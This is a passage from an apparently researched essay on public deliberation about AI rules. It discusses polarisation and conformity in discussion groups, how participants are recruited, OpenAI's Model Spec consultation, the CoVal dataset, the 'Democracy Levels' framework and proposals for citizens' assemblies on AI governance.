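Other evidence suggests that mixed groups usually avoid Sunstein's effect. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, studied town hall meetings whose organisers seated people at tables at random, and found patterns of persuasion that didn't fit group polarisation. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2023 review of 80 papers, which split about evenly between finding increases and finding decreases in polarisation. With such different groups and definitions, we'd expect an even split if the effect depends on who is in the group.

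Organisers of dialogues about AI therefore need to know how much a group's members already agree. The STELA study held separate discussions for each community, which could strengthen a view that most members already shared. But people who share an identity may disagree about chatbots, so participants' private ratings beforehand are a better guide to agreement than demographics. If a group is one-sided, the organiser could add arguments from the other side, or bring two communities together after each has met alone.

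### Conforming or reconsidering?

Even when opinions in a group become more alike, that doesn't prove conformity, because good arguments can also produce agreement. Goyal and colleagues propose looking at whether people change places. For example, if four people rate an even split of CEOs from 0 to 10 before and after a discussion, we can check whether the order of their ratings changes.

| | Before | After, in case A | After, in case B |
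|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| George | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Hana | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Ivan | 9 | 7 | 4 |

The final ratings are 3, 4, 6 and 7 in both cases, so the average and the spread are identical. In case A, everyone drifted towards the middle and stayed in the same order. In case B, Farah and Ivan swapped sides. Goyal and colleagues measure this with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every possible pair of people:

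τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

In case A, all six pairs keep their order, so τ is 1. In case B, three keep their order and three reverse, so τ is 0.

Goyal and colleagues calculated τ for Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots and an earlier one on the metaverse. At the 2023 forum, the median was 0.327 among participants and 0.385 in the control group, and participants changed places more than the control group did on 41 of the 44 questions. The result was similar on 69 of 71 questions at the earlier forum. The difference is consistent but small. At the 2023 forum, about 66% of pairs of participants kept their order, compared with 69% of pairs in the control group.

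Goyal and colleagues see the extra reordering as a sign of reconsideration, but because they compared people across the whole forum, conformity within rooms would also produce it. If everyone in George's room moves up to 8 to conform and everyone in Hana's moves down to 2, George will overtake Hana even though neither has reconsidered anything. Calculating τ separately for each room would be a better test.

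In the Habermas Machine experiments, agreement didn't rise among people who only read and rated each other's views. This is another reason to doubt that exposure to others' opinions automatically produces conformity. However, the participants did this in writing, and a live group can exert more pressure.

### What would make a view better?

Nobody can check a view on how to depict CEOs against the right answer. Luskin and colleagues suggest comparing people's views with the ones those people would hold with unlimited information and time to think, defined as the views that best fit their own values and interests. They admit that we never know what those views are. The comparison is also less helpful for a dialogue about values, where participants may be reconsidering the values that the definition takes as given.

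A shift toward moderate views isn't an improvement in itself, because an extreme view can be right. Researchers often use moderation as their standard anyway, and Lindell says it is normally seen as the desirable outcome. Four other standards are more promising.

**Better knowledge** is the easiest explanation to test, since organisers can ask factual questions before and after the discussion. It matters when an opinion depends on a fact, such as how many chief executives are women.

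**More consistent views** fit together better. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues' *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* examines a related property, whether people's rankings are "single-peaked", meaning that each person likes options less the further they are from their favourite. Suppose the options are to show 31% women, 40% women or 50% women. Single-peaked rankings help to prevent cycles, in which a majority prefers the first option to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. But someone who ranks 40% last, because it is neither accurate like 31% nor equal like 50%, is also being consistent. Single-peaked rankings therefore make it easier for a group to decide, but they don't measure how consistent each member's views are.

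Understanding opponents doesn't require agreeing with them. Kalla and Broockman's *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists* studies campaigners who tried to persuade voters on the other side. Hearing those voters' perspectives can make the campaigners less hostile to them.

**A view held after reflection** is one that a person still holds after considering the objections and letting some time pass. Organisers can test this only by asking again later.

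A change of view can meet some of these standards and fail others. Maya wants pictures of CEOs to match the workforce. She also wants girls to see as many female bosses as male ones, and she has never noticed a conflict because she thinks about half of chief executives are women. In her group, she learns that the US figure is 31%. She now knows more, but her two wishes conflict. She chooses accuracy, and decides that people who want an even split just like lying to children. Her views are consistent again, but she understands her opponents less well than before. A month later, after thinking about her own daughter, she decides that she wants the even split after all. A survey on the last day of the event would have recorded a view that she gave up after more thought.

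Tom is in the same group and also wants pictures to match the workforce. He listens to the case for an even split and can soon explain it to its supporters' satisfaction. He checks the figures and thinks about it for a week. He still believes that a generator which corrects reality in one picture will be harder to trust in others. His rating is 8 both before and after the discussion, so his opinion shift is zero. He has deliberated better than someone who moved from 8 to 5 because everybody else was at 5.

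The standards also conflicted in Li and colleagues' experiment. People who reflected in writing rated their understanding of the policy lower than people who watched the video did (by 0.20 standard deviations). This may have been progress, because people often overestimate how well they understand a policy until they try to explain it. But their positions also became slightly more extreme (by 0.14). People who talked to the chatbot rated their understanding of the other side's reasons higher than people in the other two conditions did, though this advantage mostly disappeared after everyone had a group discussion.

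Self-ratings like these are a weak test of understanding. Organisers could ask each participant to write the best case for the opposing view, then have people who hold that view judge whether it's fair. Maya would fail and Tom would pass, whichever way their ratings had moved. Organisers could also ask people privately what changed their minds and whether they're happy it did. Someone who learned a true fact will probably say yes, but someone who realises they were copying the most confident person in the room may want to return to their old opinion.

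## Whose values does a dialogue express, and who acts on them?

A dialogue expresses only the values of the people who took part, however carefully they think. Whether a developer should apply those values to everyone else depends partly on how the organisers recruited the participants.

### Three ways to find participants

Organisers can invite a random sample of a population, members of a community that an AI system affects, or people who do paid tasks online.

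| Participants | What organisers can claim to have found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Roughly what the population would think after the same process | Many people decline the invitation |
| Affected community | What people with relevant experience think, and why | Nobody chose them to speak for the rest |
| Paid online workers | What a varied set of people on one website think | People who join such websites may be unusual |

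Declined invitations can distort even a random sample. Suppose 20% of a county's residents distrust AI, and they are half as likely as everyone else to accept an invitation. Only 11% of those who accept will distrust AI. Balancing the group by age, gender and race won't correct this unless distrust correlates with those traits. Organisers could also ask about attitudes to AI on the reply form and use the answers to balance the group.

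Group dialogues usually include too few people from each community to produce meaningful percentages. The STELA study, for example, had only about 11 from each. That's enough to learn what annoys people about a chatbot and why, but not to estimate how many others share the annoyance.

Online workers are quick to recruit, and organisers can match them to the population by age or gender. They are fine for testing whether a seed topic gets a silent group talking, because researchers can randomly give the topic to some groups and not others, but their views are a poor basis for claims about what the public wants.

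### When the people most affected lose the vote

Suppose a developer asks a random sample of 1,000 people about a rule that forbids a chatbot to describe a person's face in a photograph. Many sighted people like the rule because it protects privacy, but blind people lose a way to find out what their family photos look like. If the sample includes 20 blind people who all oppose the rule, and 70% of the other 980 support it, the rule passes with 69% support.

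Discussion might not help much, because if the organisers divide everyone at random into groups of ten, about 82% of the groups will have no blind member (0.98¹⁰). A bridging score helps only if the software treats blind people as a group. Polis forms its groups from votes on all the statements, so the 20 blind people could end up scattered among people who support the rule. Remesh's score would fall to zero only if the organisers had asked who was blind.

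The organisers could recruit 200 blind people instead of 20, enough to put one or two in every group, and count each of their votes as a tenth. The percentages would still describe the population, and most participants would hear from someone who relies on the descriptions. But the blind participants would still be outvoted if they persuaded nobody.

The developer could instead let blind people decide, on the grounds that the rule affects them most. Inclusive.AI recruited blind participants because developers rarely hear from them. But volunteers have no authority over the people in the photographs, who never agreed to let a machine describe them, and a woman photographed by her stalker could argue that the rule affects her most. Other blind people may also disagree with the volunteers.

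The blind participants' experience is a good reason to reconsider the rule, perhaps by allowing descriptions of expressions and clothes but not the identification of strangers. It doesn't entitle them to decide the rule alone. They have a much stronger claim to decide something like the length of the descriptions, which hardly affects anybody else.

### Does participation need to be large?

OpenAI's 2023 grants required each team to involve at least 500 people. In *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly (2024) argue that this requirement pushed most teams towards variations on Polis. They read all ten teams' reports and heard from members of six teams.

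They question six assumptions behind the programme:

- Participation has to work for large numbers.
- It should concern one general-purpose model.
- One procedure suits every topic and community.
- The result should be abstract principles.
- People should agree on those principles.
- The participants should represent the whole public.

They write that small groups will be "silenced by larger voting blocs" or have to answer questions that assume the wrong concerns. They also doubt that principles with broad support give a model much guidance. Republicans and Democrats might agree that the wisdom of elders is important, but it isn't clear what a chatbot should do about that. And because the teams mostly asked how AI should behave, participants had little opportunity to say that they didn't need AI at all.

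Moats and Ganguly tried an alternative with a few teachers in Kolkata, whom they found through their own contacts. The teachers used ChatGPT to write quiz questions. The researchers expected cultural bias to be the problem and asked about a sentence with a quick brown fox, but the teachers didn't mind it. When ChatGPT replaced it with a sentence about Durga Puja, a local festival, there was a long pause and some chuckling. One teacher was more worried that if ChatGPT produced similar quizzes across the country, students would learn to predict the questions.

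That is a useful concern, and the researchers admit they hadn't anticipated it. But the group may not have needed to be small, since a thousand teachers could have tried the same task and written their worries on Remesh. The important differences seem to be that the participants were all teachers, used the tool before discussing it, and could name problems instead of voting on principles.

People who want large-scale dialogue can also point out that a developer often has to choose one default for everyone. A handful of teachers can find a problem but can't show how common it is. A company can also cherry-pick small exercises more easily, by looking for a community that already agrees with it.

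Several grant teams told Moats and Ganguly that they didn't have to choose between large and small exercises. Deliberation at Scale held many video calls of three or four people. Ron Eglash, who oversaw a project with African artists, proposed a branching structure in which communities use their own procedures and feed their conclusions into a larger process. Moats and Ganguly accept that large exercises can include practical tasks and focused communities. So their best point is more about what organisers ask, and whom they ask, than about how many people take part.

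### From an opinion to a rule

The opinion that reaches a developer can differ a lot from what the participant thinks. In its 2025 consultation on the Model Spec, OpenAI framed the questions by choosing the prompts and generating the answers that participants ranked. It didn't ask them to comment on the Spec itself.

OpenAI then turned the responses into proposals in two ways. In one, a researcher read them and suggested changes to the Spec, and a reasoning model judged whether participants' reasons for their rankings supported each change. In the other, a reasoning model suggested the changes and tested which ones brought the Spec closer to participants' rankings. The researcher noticed in one conversation that people would want the chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, and the automated method missed this. But a researcher can't read every response as the number of participants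 grows.

Staff made the final decisions in an internal review, weighing the public's preferences against safety policy, changes already under way, and risks such as mass manipulation. They adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI says changes to rules with higher authority in the Spec are less likely to succeed. It published its data and an account of the process, but it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

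*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that 685 of the participants came back for a follow-up study, in which they ranked new answers, so many of them could probably have been asked.

*CoVal* is a dataset of criteria for judging answers to prompts. Participants rated the criteria or wrote their own. The full version has around 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and a condensed version has up to four popular, compatible criteria for each prompt. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One participant wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context, and another wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The condensed version includes neither criterion. Its criteria for that prompt are a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies.

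In a dialogue, these two people might have discovered that they didn't disagree, because explaining why a community accepts a practice isn't the same as judging it. But participants never saw each other's criteria. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the condensed version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

### How much power does a developer hand over?

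*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) defines six "Democracy Levels" for how much power an organisation gives to a democratic process. Here is how the levels would apply to an image generator's default for the prompt "a CEO".

| Level | How the default comes about |
|---|---|
| L0 | The company writes it alone. |
| L1 | The company consults the public when it likes and decides what to do with the answers. |
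| L2 | A public process writes the exact default. It takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it by a procedure agreed in advance. |
| L3 | The public's default is binding, provided that the company is able to carry it out. |
| L4 | An agreed event, such as the release of a new generator, automatically starts a binding process. |
| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold these processes, with checks on one another. |

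Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Community Forums at L1. They put Collective Constitutional AI there too, because Anthropic hadn't committed to rules for merging, rewriting or rejecting what the public wrote. It could have reached L2 with such rules, and L3 with a binding promise to adopt the result. OpenAI's 2025 consultation also looks like L1 at most, because OpenAI decided when to hold it, what to ask and what to do with the answers.

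The levels measure power, not how democratic a process is in other ways. Meta's Oversight Board, a panel that rules on posts on Meta's platforms, reaches L4 for decisions on individual posts, but it isn't meant to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess the quality of the process separately, including whether participants are representative and well informed. They warn that a developer who hands over power before the process is good enough could be bound by a bad decision.

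They see the strongest case for handing over power when a decision affects third parties, people can't easily avoid its effects, and the effects are large enough to justify the cost. The CEO default meets the first two conditions, since it also affects people who never use the generator. An assembly on that default alone would probably not be worth the cost, but one on how generators depict people in general might be.

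Some people object that users should choose for themselves. Ovadya and colleagues agree about most choices, but not about those with serious effects on others. Another objection is that public processes would slow AI development. They reply that better methods can make the processes faster, and the Remesh policies, which took about two weeks each, are some evidence for this. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects that more participation uses a lot of resources, and would rather make existing government bodies more democratic. That might be a better way to make laws about AI, but companies would still write their own defaults where no law applies.

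### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Most of the public input that developers collected in these two years came from surveys and interviews, in which participants didn't hear from one another. OpenAI published *Sharing the latest Model Spec* in February 2025, after pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some of the changes. The consultation in which participants ranked answers followed in August. OpenAI's March 2026 account of how it maintains the Spec describes public feedback as one input among several. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from various departments approve the final version.

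Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes a far larger survey, which asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Many wanted more time for life outside work. All of them already used Claude and had accepted an invitation, so their answers can't represent people who avoid it. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, the research team's web page, says the company uses the team's findings to change Claude's behaviour, but doesn't link any particular change to these answers. Askell and colleagues credit many people "at Anthropic and beyond", along with several Claude models, for contributing to Claude's constitution, but they don't describe a public process for approving it.

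A survey is not a dialogue, even if its sample is representative. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) collected the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries. The results show how much people's preferences vary, which a developer needs to know, but not which preferences people would keep after hearing an objection. *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) similarly argues that, for regulation, polls provide only broad indicators of what the public might accept.

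The industry-wide forum on AI agents in November 2025 was a real dialogue, but it was far smaller than these surveys, and its conclusions did not bind any of the companies. The clearest case of a company using words from a public exchange in a product came earlier. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used one clause from the public's 2023 constitution to train a model it released.

### Proposals for independent bodies

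Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want a global citizens' assembly that is independent of AI companies and national governments. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can catch a hare alone. All the hunters would rather have the stag, and they chase a hare only if they expect the others to abandon the hunt. Landemore and Tang argue that companies and countries would likewise prefer to slow down together but don't trust their rivals to do it.

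If that's right, they need assurance more than they need a world government to force them. Outside evaluators could check whether each company keeps its word, but a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators who were brought in by the company and apply the company's own risk thresholds. Landemore and Tang therefore also want a witness that every side finds credible, and they think an assembly representing humanity's diversity could be one.

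The proposal depends on the stag hunt being the right comparison. If a country would gain by racing ahead even when it trusted everyone else to slow down, a credible witness wouldn't change its decision. Members of the public also can't inspect a model, so they would still depend on evaluators. And governments might not find the assembly credible. With seats in proportion to population, an assembly of 100 would have about four Americans, and members from countries that punish dissent might not feel free to speak.

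The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign with the more modest aim of adding the conclusions of community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. That dialogue opened in July 2026 with governments, technology companies, academics, civil society and technical experts, according to *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (Davison, 2026). At the end of July, the campaign published recommendations for the next dialogue. The track would probably be L1, because the UN dialogue is a forum for discussion and can't make law. Somebody would also have to combine the results of assemblies with different participants and questions, and would have a lot of influence over what the UN heard.

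Binding decisions may be easier to try in smaller institutions. People Powered's *Who Should Decide the Future of AI?* (2026) reports that six universities let students help make their rules on AI. A university can put such rules into effect itself, and the students who help write them are also subject to them. But the rules control how people use AI on campus, not how a company trains the model.

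### Does having no power keep people quiet?

Someone who expects the organisers to ignore the result has less reason to speak. At a conference that Moats and Ganguly describe, Marci Harris of the civic technology organisation POPVOX called exercises with nothing at stake "market research". Many of the grant teams had the impression that OpenAI wasn't very interested in the results, and participants could easily have suspected the same. Moats and Ganguly hope that people who own an AI tool together will take part more enthusiastically, but they didn't test this.

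The evidence that a lack of power discourages participation is thin. Shortall and colleagues cite research linking low participation to the belief that deliberation protects existing power, but people who believe this may differ in many other ways from people who don't. Some Inclusive.AI participants doubted that developers would act on their votes, yet ratings of the process were still generally high. In the 2021 Deliberative Poll that Kim analysed, whose results were not binding, about 90% of participants spoke on the first day. So a lack of power doesn't silence most people once they have joined. It might still have kept others from accepting the invitation, which the transcripts can't show.

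Giving participants real power could also make some of them quieter. Someone may suggest an odd idea in a discussion with no consequences, but hesitate if it could become a rule for millions of users.

A developer could test this by promising some groups, chosen at random, a written reply to every recommendation, and then keeping the promise. Researchers could compare how many people accepted the invitation if the promise was included in it, or how many spoke if the developer made the promise only after people arrived. None of the studies described so far has tried either.
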